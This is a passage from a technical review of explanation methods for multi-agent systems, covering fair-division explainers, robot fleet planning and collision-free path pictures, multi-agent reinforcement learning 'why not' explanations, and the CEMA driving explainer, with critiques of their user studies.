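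Zahedi and colleagues also tested AITA on students, who imagined dividing the work of cooking a restaurant meal, doing a class project or writing a paper. Participants could accept AITA's allocation as fair or pick an alternative from a short list. Of the 38 people who saw the first two scenarios, 84% accepted the allocation for the meal and 86% accepted it for the project. Of the 40 who saw the paper-writing scenario, 55% accepted the allocation.

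Only the people who picked an alternative received an explanation. In the first two scenarios, they compared the negotiation tree with an empty explanation, which just told them that others would not accept their proposal and that it didn't guarantee good results for the team. They also compared it with a verbose one that gave all the costs for every allocation. The 2020 version of the paper gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

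| Explanation | Meal: understandable | Meal: convincing | Project: understandable | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Verbose | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation tree | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

People found the tree the most convincing of the three explanations overall and the empty one the least, and the differences among the three were significant (p = 0.001). But judging from the percentages, only about six people rated the explanations for the meal and about five rated those for the project. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the three were equally understandable. However, their test counted ratings as equal if they differed by less than 1.5 points, a very wide margin on a five-point scale, and people found the tree the hardest to understand for the project, which had more tasks. In the paper-writing scenario, people saw only the tree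 and found it understandable and moderately convincing.

### Understanding or acquiescence?

Fewer complaints could mean that people see why the decision was reasonable, or just that they have given up. People in these studies reported how satisfied, convinced or inclined to complain they were, but weren't tested on what they had understood.

People did not accept every response. The apology barely changed satisfaction in the study by Zehtabi and colleagues, and the empty explanation convinced few people in the study by Zahedi and colleagues. But an apology is easy to recognise as a non-answer. The abstract explanation in the knapsack scenario raised satisfaction even though it was not much more informative. The program had already maximised total utility, so "Total utility would decrease" is true of almost any request it turns down, and Tal learns nothing from it about the bed or about who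 would lose what.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each practice question, one group read an informative explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read placebo explanations, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help.

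People who had read the informative explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 for the group with no explanation. The difference from the no-explanation group was not significant (p = 0.073), but the informed group earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either of the others. The two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the program that gave them, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which explanations taught people something.

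In the wedding scenario in the second study by Zehtabi and colleagues, the desire to complain fell from 3.27 to about 2.6 after either kind of explanation, although people were no more satisfied with where they were sitting. Here too, they may have learned that a complaint would be unreasonable, or only that it would be useless.

Understanding can also lead to more complaints. Tal might follow every line of the table and still object that the program maximised the total without considering how evenly it shared the space, storing five of Ziv's items and only two of Tal's. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied 71 people in 23 groups who used an algorithm to divide goods. Showing people how their inputs had led to the result made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. An explanation that makes someone angrier may be the better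 one if the result really is unfair to them.

A stronger test would ask Tal to predict whether the program would store a sofa instead. As with Winikoff's study of trust, it would also have to include some mistakes, because Zehtabi and colleagues used only optimal allocations.

Letting the group discuss the allocation and change it did make results seem fairer throughout the study by Lee and colleagues. A comparison like CMAoE's could be a good start for that discussion. The program has only the ratings, 4 from Bob for his bed and 2 from Alice for hers, but once Bob sees that his bed is the one in the way, he may offer to keep it somewhere else.

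## Robot fleets: explaining assignments and showing that paths do not collide

The programs for dividing tasks and goods assume that their input is correct, but someone who supervises a team of robots can't count on that. The supervisor has to approve the plan before the robots set off, and if the planner has the wrong speed for one robot, the plan it rates best may work poorly in practice. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore designed the explanations in *CE-MRS* to either justify a plan or help the supervisor find the mistake behind it.

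### Following a foil through the whole plan

A plan for several robots has three parts. Task allocation determines which robot does which task, scheduling determines when, and motion planning determines the routes. These parts depend on each other. For example, if a slower robot takes over a task, every task that has to wait for that one may start later. The planner takes as input each robot's speed and traits (such as its carrying capacity or whether it has a forklift), the traits that each task requires, and the order in which certain tasks must happen.

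The supervisor specifies a foil by asking one or more questions of the form "why isn't this robot doing that task?" CE-MRS changes the allocation accordingly, keeps the rest of it fixed, and has the planner work out a new schedule and new routes. CMAoE instead re-solves the problem with the foil enforced, so it may also give other agents different tasks.

If the foil is impossible, the explanation gives the cause: a robot lacks a required trait, tasks would happen in the wrong order, or no route exists. Otherwise, the program compares the two plans. It keeps every difference in which robot does which task, but keeps a difference in total time, the time for one task or one robot's working time only if it exceeds 10%. It then puts the remaining differences into sentence templates. Explanation length here is the number of differences. The threshold removes small differences, but the program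 doesn't test whether those left are sufficient, so the explanation may be neither the smallest possible nor subset-minimal.

In one example, the plan sends an ambulance to clear some debris, and the foil sends a dump truck. According to the explanation, the foil would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and the ambulance travels at 40 metres per second while the dump truck travels at 4. The ambulance's correct speed is 8 metres per second, so the supervisor can see that the planner's figure is wrong. The explanation is still faithful, because the planner did use 40.

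The percentages in the same explanation are misleading. The foil is listed as taking 32% more time, but 63.4 is 39% more than 45.55. The program seems to divide the difference by the average of the two times. Clearing the debris is listed as taking 154% more time, but if the program calculated that figure the same way, it would actually take nearly eight times as long.

### Better repairs, but no better approval

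Schneider and colleagues tested CE-MRS against CMAoE's tables in person, with 11 people in each group. Each participant reviewed six emergency plans for four robots and seven tasks, such as clearing debris, rescuing people and defusing a bomb. Two plans were based on correct input and four on input with five mistakes each. Participants first judged, without any explanation, whether a plan was right. If they suspected mistakes, they could try out foils, read the explanations and correct the input until they thought it was right or gave up.

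| | CMAoE | CE-MRS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the original plan | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| Mistakes corrected | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Unnecessary corrections (average) | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Scenarios that ended with a mistake remaining | 100% | 75% |
| Correct verdicts on the final plan | 22.7% | 18.2% |

People who used CE-MRS corrected significantly more mistakes about robots' traits and tasks' requirements, but not about speeds. This fits what each group saw. CMAoE's tables list times, which give a clue to a wrong speed, but they contain no traits, and for some impossible foils CMAoE returned only an error message. CE-MRS displayed the values that participants had to check. The study therefore shows that seeing the relevant input helps people, but not how much the contrast added, because no group saw the input without a foil.

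The verdicts are less encouraging. At the start, they were not much more accurate than rejecting every plan, which would have been right 67% of the time. At the end, most verdicts in both groups were wrong. Since most scenarios still contained mistakes, people must usually have approved plans that they hadn't finished repairing. Schneider and colleagues point out that neither method is designed to judge a whole plan. But supervisors have to decide whether to approve the whole plan, and an answer about one foil can't reveal a mistake they didn't think to ask about.

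### What people ask about robots' paths

To find out which questions come up in practice, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts on planning for warehouses, mines and computer games, and sent a questionnaire to ten more. Their paper, *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, lists 23 kinds of why-question. One, why the agents took one path when the user expected another, is explicitly contrastive. Others concern waiting, deadlock, congestion, or why the same agent always goes first.

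The experts also criticised some sample explanations. One, a counterfactual explanation, gave the priority an agent would need to get the expected path. Several experts objected that such explanations covered one agent and left out the effects on the rest. In their experience, congestion often starts with a single event, such as a robot blocking a passage, that sets off a chain of delays. They wanted an explanation to identify that event and the agents that mattered most.

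They added that most real fleets use fast planners that don't guarantee the best plan. The faithful answer to "why not the other path?" may then be that the planner never evaluated it, and "the other path would have been slower" may be false. These are the views of people who build planners, though, and warehouse staff might ask for a different kind of explanation.

*maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) answers some of these questions by turning a planner's log into a database that can trace a robot's wait back to the conflict it avoided. In a study with 28 computer science students and faculty, participants found the system's sentences clearer than the raw log in 159 of 167 choices. This was an easy comparison because the log was mostly coordinates, and participants didn't have to use the sentences to find a fault or make a decision.

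A supervisor who asks "why is this plan feasible?", one of the questions on the experts' list, may have no foil in mind and may only want to be sure that the robots won't collide. CE-MRS can explain why the planner chose this plan over another, but the supervisor still has to trust the planner about collisions. Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *Explainable Multi Agent Path Finding*, offer pictures that let a person verify that the robots won't collide but don't explain why the planner chose those routes.

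### Pictures in which no paths cross

Almagor and Lahijanian cut the plan into time segments in which no two robots use the same cell of the map, and draw one picture of the routes for each segment. If no lines meet in a picture, the robots can't meet during that segment. The length of the explanation is the number of pictures. A single drawing of all the routes isn't enough, because two lines may cross even though the robots reach the crossing at different times. A video shows the timing, but the viewer has to watch every pair of robots at once.

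Take a grid with columns A to E and rows 1 to 4. Robot 1 crosses it from left to right, and robot 2 goes from C1 to C3 and stays there:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | E2 |
| Robot 2 | C1 | C2 | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Both robots use C2, but at different times. The procedure starts a segment at time 1 and extends it one step at a time as long as the paths stay separate. At time 3, robot 1 enters C2, which robot 2 visited at time 2. The first picture therefore ends at time 2, and the second starts at time 3. From then on, robot 1 uses C2, D2 and E2 while robot 2 stays in C3, so the second picture covers the rest of the plan.

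This greedy procedure is fast and always finds an explanation with the fewest possible pictures for a given plan. It makes the first segment as long as possible, so no other division of the plan can have a longer one. The second segment of any other division therefore starts no later than the procedure's, so it can't end later either, and the same holds for every segment after it.

The pictures also show that the plan can tolerate delays. Within a segment, no two robots use the same cell, even at different times, so a robot that runs late can't hit another one as long as nobody starts the next segment early. On a grid, however, the pictures leave out the move from the last step of one segment to the first step of the next. If two neighbouring robots swapped places during that move, they would collide, yet both pictures could look safe. A correct planner never produces such a swap, but a supervisor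 who doesn't want to rely on the planner also has to compare where the robots end in one picture with where they start in the next.

### Why it is hard to find a plan that needs few pictures

Some plans need many pictures even when they are divided as well as possible. If one robot follows another down a corridor, it keeps entering the cell that the leader has just left, so every step needs a new picture. If the follower waits until the leader is out of the corridor, two pictures are enough, but the trip takes much longer. The planner can therefore shorten the explanation by choosing a different plan. In the grid example, robot 1 could go around robot 2 through row 4, which takes eight moves instead of four but needs only one picture.

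Finding such a plan is much harder than dividing an existing one into pictures. Almagor and Lahijanian prove that deciding whether there is a plan with at most a given number of pictures is NP-complete, even for two robots if some connections on the map are one-way. With a limit of one picture, the planner has to find routes that never share a cell, which was already known to be NP-hard.

To avoid ordinary collisions, a planner only needs to track the robots' current positions. Two robots on a map of 1,000 cells have at most a million combinations of positions. To count pictures, the planner must also remember which robot, if any, has visited each cell during the current segment. That gives three possibilities per cell, so there can be up to 3^1000 different records. The work can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the map, even with only two robots.

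Almagor and Lahijanian's search often ran out of time or memory. When it finished, using one fewer picture to explain the plan usually made the plan only slightly longer. In one case with three robots, going from three pictures to two lengthened the plan from 43 steps to 45. But on a map of small rooms, also with three robots, going from two pictures to one lengthened it from 46 steps to 76.

### Treating an extra picture as a conflict

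For larger teams, *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) adapts a standard method for planning paths. Conflict-based search first plans each robot's path while ignoring the other robots. If two robots would collide, it creates two versions of the problem, each forbidding one of the two robots from being in the cell where they collide at that time. It replans that robot's path in each version and repeats the process until it finds a plan without collisions.

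If a plan has too many pictures, the adapted method, XG-CBS, treats a cut between them in the same way. In the grid example, the cut occurs because robot 1 enters C2 at time 3 after robot 2 was there at time 2. XG-CBS creates one version of the problem that forbids robot 1 from being in C2 at time 3 and another that forbids robot 2 from being there at time 2. It explores the plans with the fewest segments first and uses path length only to break ties.

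How well this works depends on how the program replans a single robot. The usual choice is the shortest path that obeys the new rule. Robot 1 would then wait one step and enter C2 at time 4, and the plan would still need two pictures. Kottinger and colleagues therefore tried three other ways of replanning:

- XG-A* considers every path that adds no pictures before any path that adds one. It finds the detour through row 4, but it has to remember the visited cells, so it is slow on large maps.
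- WXG-A* minimises a weighted sum of the number of pictures and the path length. It has to remember the visited cells too, and the best weights differ from case to case.
- SR-A* treats every cell that another robot uses during a segment as blocked for that whole segment. It finds the detour without having to remember the visited cells, but in other cases it can miss solutions.

Shortest-path search and XG-A* each did better in some cases. At a road crossing with four robots, XG-A* found a one-picture plan in 0.05 seconds, while shortest-path search failed to find one in 15 minutes. In another case, where small changes to the paths were enough, shortest-path search found a two-picture plan in 0.44 seconds and XG-A* ran out of time. On the largest benchmark, with 30 robots on a 33-by-33 grid, SR-A* cut the number of pictures from about 24 to six. It took about as much computing time as ordinary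 conflict-based search, so the main drawback was longer paths.

Real robots move continuously rather than jumping from cell to cell, and they can't stop or turn instantly. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) extended the method to continuous motion. Consecutive segments share an end point, which closes the gap between pictures. The user sets a limit on the number of pictures, and the planner discards any partial plan that exceeds it. For three robots in a hallway, planning took about 4 seconds on average without a limit, 6 seconds with a limit of two pictures and 29 seconds with a limit of one. With the one-picture limit, 6.5% of the runs found no plan within 100 seconds. In a simpler test with two robots and a limit of one picture, the planner succeeded in 91% of the runs when it checked the limit throughout planning, but in only 7% when it checked only complete plans.

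### Is a plan with fewer pictures easier to check?

In *Temporal segmentation in multi agent path finding with applications to explainability*, Almagor, Kottinger and Lahijanian (2024) aim to convey that a plan is free of collisions with as little information as possible. They draw on neuroscience to argue that this suits people, since the brain detects crossing lines at an early stage of vision and people should therefore notice them quickly. That is plausible for three robots in an open space, but none of the experiments measured whether supervisors check a plan faster or miss fewer collisions with these pictures than with a slow video.

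The number of pictures is also a rough measure of the effort needed to check them. Six pictures of 30 robots each can contain up to 180 lines, some long and close together, so 24 pictures with shorter lines might be easier to check. In continuous motion, robots can also touch even when their lines stay apart, because robots have width. Kottinger and colleagues say that the definition extends easily to robots with a shape, but the supervisor would then have to look for narrow gaps as well as crossings.

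These doubts matter more here than for the other methods, because shortening the explanation can delay the robots. In one MAPS-X example, lowering the limit from three pictures to two made a robot wait outside a corridor until the other robot was far ahead. If the supervisor asks why it is waiting, the faithful answer is that the wait makes the plan easier to check. The delay is worthwhile only if the pictures help people catch enough collisions, and nobody has measured how many they catch.

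## Learned team behaviour: the missing conditions that answer "why not?"

When robots follow a plan, a program can answer "why not?" by comparing that plan with another. A team that has learned by trial and error has no plan to compare, because each robot takes the action its policy selects at the moment. But if two robots don't rescue a victim, a program can search records of the team's behaviour for occasions when they did rescue him, and find what was different. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have developed this approach in three papers. The "fact" to be explained is that the robots don't do a task in some situation, the "foil" is that they do it, and the explanation's length is the number of conditions in the answer.

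### Why the order of events is uncertain

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. A centralised team has one joint policy that uses the states of all the agents to choose an action for each. In a decentralised team, each agent has its own policy and acts on what it can observe, which may be only the neighbouring cells of a grid.

Methods made for single agents are hard to apply to either kind of team. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) attributes this to the way agents depend on one another and keep changing, which obscures cause and effect across the team.

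Decentralised teams add another difficulty because they have no shared clock. Suppose robot 1's record shows that it fought a fire and then removed an obstacle, and robot 4's record shows that it checked the stairs. The records do not show whether robot 4 checked the stairs before or after the fire was out. That order matters because the answer to a "why not?" question is often that something else had to happen first.

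### Centralised teams and the relevance filter

The first of the three papers, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), dealt with centralised teams. It built on a method that Hayes and Shah published in 2017 for single agents. The program monitors the trained team and reduces each state to true-or-false features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. It then searches for the shortest logical formula that separates the states in question from the others, and uses a template to turn the formula into a sentence.

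In the paper's example, a flying robot and two ground robots search a disaster site. Removing the obstacle takes both ground robots, and rescuing the victim takes the flying robot and one ground robot. When someone asked why the ground robots weren't removing the obstacle, the adapted single-agent method generated the explanation that the first ground robot did not detect the obstacle. This explanation is short, but it omits that the job takes two robots.

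Boggess and colleagues therefore added a relevance filter. For each task, a person specifies which robots and features matter and which actions the robots must take together. With the filter, the program answered that neither ground robot detected the obstacle. This answer was better and longer than the one without the filter, though the filter shortened the answers to most other questions.

In a test of the filter, 116 people answered six questions about the robots with each kind of explanation. They got 5.2 right on average with the filter and 2.3 without it. Judging by the sample questions, most of which had only "yes" and "no" as options, someone who guessed would also have got a little over two right, so people seem to have learned nothing from the unfiltered explanations. Participants also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven measures, including satisfaction and trust.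 But the designers had told the program which tasks need cooperation, so some of what people learned came from the designers and not from the team's observed behaviour.

### Questions about a sequence of tasks

People may also want to know why a team doesn't do its tasks in another order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let the person propose a partial plan as the foil. In one example, the team's own plan has three steps:

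1. Robots II and III fight the fire.
2. Robots I and II remove the obstacle.
3. Robots I and III rescue the victim.

Someone asks why the team doesn't have robots I and II remove the obstacle first, then have robot I rescue the victim alone and robots II and III fight the fire. The program searches a model of the team's recorded behaviour for any run that fits this order, which would prove that the team can follow it. If the program finds none, the order may still be possible because the records may be incomplete, so it runs the team some more from the most promising states.

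If the program still finds nothing, it takes the first task that fails and compares the states in which the team completed that task to the other states. Here it finds that the fire has to come before the obstacle. The program then changes the proposed plan as little as possible to fix this and checks it again. Now the rescue fails, because robot I needs robot III's help. Once the program fixes that too, the plan works and the program stops. The explanation gives one reason for each failure, so here it has two.

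In one study, 88 people read why one plan would fail and then judged whether a new plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with these explanations and 0.6 with a baseline adapted from a single-agent method. The baseline explained only the first failure, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could have answered their sample question correctly without the second reason. So the study mainly shows that people do badly when an explanation omits something they need.

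The ratings were more mixed. People found the fuller explanations significantly more satisfying and detailed, but not significantly more complete. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't judge completeness because they didn't know how many failures a plan contained. If so, asking people to rate completeness is a poor way to test whether an explanation is too short.

### Turning runs into diagrams

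For decentralised teams, the program first has to work out what is known about the order of events. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this with a Hasse diagram, which shows which items come before which and omits every arrow that others already imply. Suppose that four robots have these records from one run:

| Robot | First task | Second task |
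|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire | Obstacle |
| 2 | Obstacle | Victim |
| 3 | Victim | |
| 4 | Stairs | |

The program goes through the robots one at a time. It draws a box for each new task, or adds the robot's name if the box already exists, and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. A robot's first task gets an arrow from the start. The program treats robots that share a task as finishing it at the same moment, so shared tasks connect the robots' separate records.

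The result is a chain from fire to obstacle to victim, with the stairs on a separate branch. The diagram shows that the fire came before the rescue, although no robot did both. The program removes the arrows from the start to the obstacle and to the victim, the first tasks of robots 2 and 3, because the chain already implies them. No arrow connects the stairs and the rescue, so their order is uncertain.

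Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram always includes all of each robot's tasks and preserves their order. Strictly, an arrow means only that one task preceded another in that run, though they describe it as meaning that the first task must precede the second. For example, Robot 1 may have fought the fire first just because it was closer.

### From a truth table to a sentence

Suppose someone asks why robots 2 and 3 don't rescue the victim when only the fire is out. The program collects runs in which those two robots rescued the victim and notes which tasks came before the rescue. If it is unclear whether a task came before the rescue, the program counts it as done but records the uncertainty. The first row of the table shows the situation the person asked about, with 1 for each task that is done. In the other rows, 1 means that the task was done before the rescue. In the second run,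 the robots left the fire and the stairs until after the rescue.

| | Fire out | Obstacle removed | Stairs checked | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| First run | 1 | 1 | 1 (uncertain) | Yes |
| Second run | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The program then applies Quine–McCluskey minimisation, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas. It starts from the full description of the situation, in which the fire is out, the obstacle is in place and nobody has checked the stairs. It can merge two descriptions that differ in only one feature into a shorter one without that feature, as long as the shorter one doesn't fit any successful run. It can also use combinations that never occurred in these mergers, such as all three tasks being undone.

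Dropping the fire condition leaves "obstacle in place, stairs unchecked". Dropping the stairs condition as well leaves "obstacle in place", which fits neither successful run. No more conditions can be dropped, so the template produces a sentence such as "The obstacle must be removed for robots 2 and 3 to rescue the victim."

The procedure also finds the explanation "fire out, stairs unchecked". Neither successful run meets both conditions, but if either condition were removed, one of the runs would meet the other. The explanation is therefore subset-minimal, but it has two conditions, so the explanation about the obstacle is the smallest.

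The program uses "may" when the difference depends on events whose order is uncertain. Suppose the first run is the only one on record, and someone asks why the robots don't rescue the victim when the fire is out and the obstacle is gone. The only difference from the successful run is that the stairs haven't been checked, and nobody knows whether robot 4 checked them before the rescue. The program answers that the stairs may need to be checked. This is sensible because the records don't establish that the check is required, but they offer no other possible reason.

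### Recognising a failure and fixing it

A formula that separates failure from success needn't contain everything the team needs to succeed. Suppose the team had removed the obstacle and checked the stairs before the rescue in every successful run, but had done neither in the situation the question is about. Either missing task is enough to distinguish that situation from the successes, so the shortest formula contains only one of them. Someone who reads only about the obstacle might have it cleared and find that the robots still don't move.

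The shortest answer can be too short when all the conditions are necessary, but it can also look too demanding when they are alternatives. Suppose there are two routes to the victim, and the team only removed the obstacle in some runs and only checked the stairs in others. The shortest formula then has to include both missing tasks, although either one would be enough for a rescue.

The relevance filter's answer avoided the first problem by mentioning both ground robots, although either one's failure to detect the obstacle would have been enough to distinguish that state from the successes. For someone who wants to get the task done, a list of every missing condition that the successful runs shared would be safer than the shortest formula, even if it is longer.

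### How large the answers become

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated domains: search and rescue, gathering food, delivering goods in a warehouse, and a maze where robots hold doors open for each other by standing on pressure plates. The largest teams had nine robots and the longest task list had 19 tasks, though not in the same test. The baseline explained each robot separately and then combined the answers. For questions about when robots do a task, the answers had these numbers of conditions:

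| Domain (robots, tasks) | "Must" | "May" | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food gathering (9, 9) | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4, 19) | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates (7, 6) | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The program produced every answer in less than a second, and each was shorter than the baseline's. But 11 conditions is still a lot to read, and an answer listing 153 things that may be necessary is useless. The warehouse robots worked so independently that the program could not establish any order. Some conditions only restate the question. In one of the paper's examples, the conditions for agents 2 and 4 to complete task C include agent 2 completing task C and agent 4 completing task C.

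The results were similar for teams whose robots had trained separately. Separate training did not work in the largest food and warehouse settings, so these tests used smaller ones. The method often gave longer answers than the baseline to questions about what the robots do next, because it added the tasks that might follow. Boggess and colleagues don't report the length of "why not?" answers.

Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warned that answers for decentralised teams could become long and repetitive. She proposed using language models to condense them, but noted that the models might alter crucial information. Condensing 153 uncertain conditions would also require a way to decide which of them matter, and the records don't contain one.

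The diagrams are also compact, though less so than a direct comparison with the baseline suggests. In search and rescue, a diagram had eight boxes, while the baseline's graphs had 534. But each diagram covers one run, and the baseline's graphs cover 100. All 100 search-and-rescue runs produced different diagrams, so together they had about 800 boxes. Boggess and colleagues suggest showing people the most frequent diagram, but in search and rescue no diagram occurred more than once.

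### Somebody has to choose the features

The minimisation step limits how many features the program can consider. A formula can require a feature to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n features allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions. Ten features allow about 59,000 and 20 allow about 3.5 billion. The worst-case running time grows at nearly the same rate.

The centralised example had 18 features, six for each of three robots, which allow about 387 million combinations. For the question about the victim, the relevance filter kept two features per robot, which cut the number of combinations to 729. With four robots, the program answered a "when" question in about 31 milliseconds with the filter, but failed to answer it within an hour without the filter.

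The decentralised method also relies on people to pick the relevant features, and it can't report a condition they left out. If the robots fail to rescue the victim because one has a low battery, and battery level isn't on the list, the program will look for some other difference and may find one that has nothing to do with the failure. The resulting explanation will look as convincing as a correct one.

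The features can also fail to distinguish when an agent takes one action rather than another. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) notes that an earlier program called APE, apparently the one by Hayes and Shah, gives no condition for an action that occurs in every possible state and can give the same explanation for different actions.

### What people learned from the answers

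Boggess and colleagues ran two small studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people used both the diagrams and the baseline's graphs to answer questions about which robots do which tasks and in what order. The diagrams appeared as a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules for the three most frequent plans. People averaged 4.25 correct answers out of six with the diagrams and 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the diagrams higher on only one of seven ratings, completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and with that many ratings the difference could be chance.

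The second study tested the explanations that answer questions such as "why not?". Each of the 21 participants answered six questions with the new explanations and six with the baseline, in scenarios with four robots and four tasks. For "why not?", they saw a map on which the robots had failed at a task, read the explanation, and predicted whether the robots would succeed on a second map, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

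People did significantly better with the new explanations on all three types of question, and the gap was widest for "why not?", at almost three standard deviations. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven measures, including trust, and did not take longer to answer. Their answers are better evidence than ratings alone, because people had to apply the explanation to a new case.

But the baseline had no "may" conditions, so it gave people little reason to answer "maybe". For one question about what happens next, people had to select every task that could follow, but the baseline listed only those certain to follow. The study therefore shows that people can use information about uncertainty. It doesn't show how much the "may" conditions helped, because the baseline also omitted other information about how the robots' tasks depend on each other. It also doesn't show that a shorter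 answer helps, because the two methods differed in content as well as length.

Boggess and colleagues intend the answers for an operator who sets priorities and allocates resources during a rescue, but their participants were observers who only answered questions about the robots. An operator who reads that the stairs may need checking has to decide whether to send someone, and can't tell from the word "may" how likely that is to help.

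### A difference need not be a cause

All three methods compare situations that occurred, and a condition can separate success from failure without causing either. Suppose robot 1 always starts next to the fire and has learned to put it out straight away. The fire will be out before every recorded rescue, so the program may report that the fire must be out before a rescue, even if the other robots would have rescued the victim while it was still burning. Recording more runs won't help if the team always behaves the same way.

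The condition may also be something the robots couldn't have known. In three of the four domains, a decentralised robot could see only one cell in each direction. If the fire was on the far side of the map, the robot couldn't see that it was out, so that can't have been its reason for approaching the victim. The answer may describe the team's behaviour accurately, but it isn't faithful to how that robot decided.

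The program uses other runs, in which the whole team may have behaved differently. It also does not work out what would have happened if the robots had attempted the rescue in the situation the person asked about, either with the other robots held fixed or with them responding to the foil. To find out whether the fire matters, one would have to leave it burning in a simulator and see whether the rescue still happens. Some methods for explaining automated driving run this kind of test. According to *CausalXRL*, few methods for explaining reinforcement learning use causal inference.

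Even a change of wording would help. "In every recorded rescue, the fire was out first" is about as short as "the fire must be out", and it claims no more than the records support.

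## Driving in traffic: simulating what other vehicles would have done

A program can test whether another car caused an automated car to change lanes by removing that car from a simulation and running the scene again. But traffic contains many possible causes to test, and a passenger wants to hear about only one or two. Two programs for explaining automated driving therefore use a theory of how people choose which causes to mention.

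### How people pick a cause

Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas published this theory, the counterfactual effect size model, in 2023. In this model, people imagine alternatives similar to what happened, and they cite a cause if the outcome tends to vary with it across those alternatives. Suppose a drunk driver crashes into a tree. In similar imagined cases, he crashes when drunk but not when sober. He would still have crashed without the tree, so people tend to blame the alcohol instead.

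A correlation can measure how closely the outcome follows the cause. Suppose someone imagines 100 ways in which a scene on a two-lane road could have gone:

| | Automated car changes lanes | Automated car stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | 54 | 6 |
| Car ahead keeps its speed | 4 | 36 |

The correlation is about 0.79, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link, so the slowing is a good candidate for the explanation. If the automated car changes lanes equally often whether or not a van is waiting in a side road, the correlation for the van is 0 and the explanation can omit it. The explanation can also omit the dry road if the road is dry in all 100 cases. This fits Hilton's view that people treat whatever the fact and the foil share as background.

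The correlation also depends on which alternatives people imagine. If the car ahead slowed down in 95 of the 100 cases, and the automated car still changed lanes in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others, the correlation would drop to about 0.50.

### Sampling a hundred futures

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned the theory into a program called CEMA. In their main example, another car cuts in front of an automated car and slows down, and the automated car moves to the left lane. When a passenger asks why, CEMA takes three steps:

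1. It rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 futures from there. In each one, it draws a destination and a route for every other vehicle from the automated car's own predictions, and the car's planner decides what to do.
3. It compares the futures in which the car changed lanes with those in which it didn't.

CEMA finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing the average rewards, such as those for journey time and avoiding collisions, in the two groups of futures. This resembles the subtraction in reward decomposition. It finds causes outside the car by describing the vehicles with yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle is slowing down, and then fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each feature by how well it predicts the lane change.

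CEMA explains that changing lanes will shorten the trip. If the passenger asks why, it adds that the other car will be slower, and if they ask again, it says that the car will slow down and turn right. The length of an explanation here is the number of causes it gives, usually one or two. CEMA ranks the causes but doesn't test how many are enough to justify the action, so its explanations may be neither the smallest possible nor subset-minimal.

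CEMA draws the other vehicles' routes from predictions, so the vehicles can behave differently from how they actually did, but they don't respond to the foil.

In four scenarios, the causes CEMA found agreed with experts' explanations. It still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave 180 features. The weights also hardly changed when they made the predictions about other drivers much vaguer. They count this as robustness, but it may also reflect a departure from the theory. A regression weight depends mainly on how much a cause changes the odds of the action, not on how common the cause is, so it needn't fall as the correlation above does, from 0.79 to 0.50.

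To test CEMA, Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people watch videos of the scenarios and write their own explanations. Another 200 people then rated a mix of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which was not significant (p = 0.21). When CEMA's explanations weren't marked in bold, the gap was 0.22 points, which was significant. The raters therefore judged CEMA's explanations to be at least as good as those of careful non-experts.

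The evidence on trust is weaker. Half of the participants filled in a trust questionnaire before rating the explanations and half did so afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group (by 0.11 points, p < 0.05), but people had written most of the explanations they read, so the increase may not be due to CEMA. Trust also remained low, and several participants wanted the car to drive more cautiously. When a passenger asks why the car didn't stop to give way, CEMA's explanation is that stopping would have made the trip longer, which may be faithful but is unlikely to reassure a nervous passenger.

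### Letting a language model choose the tests

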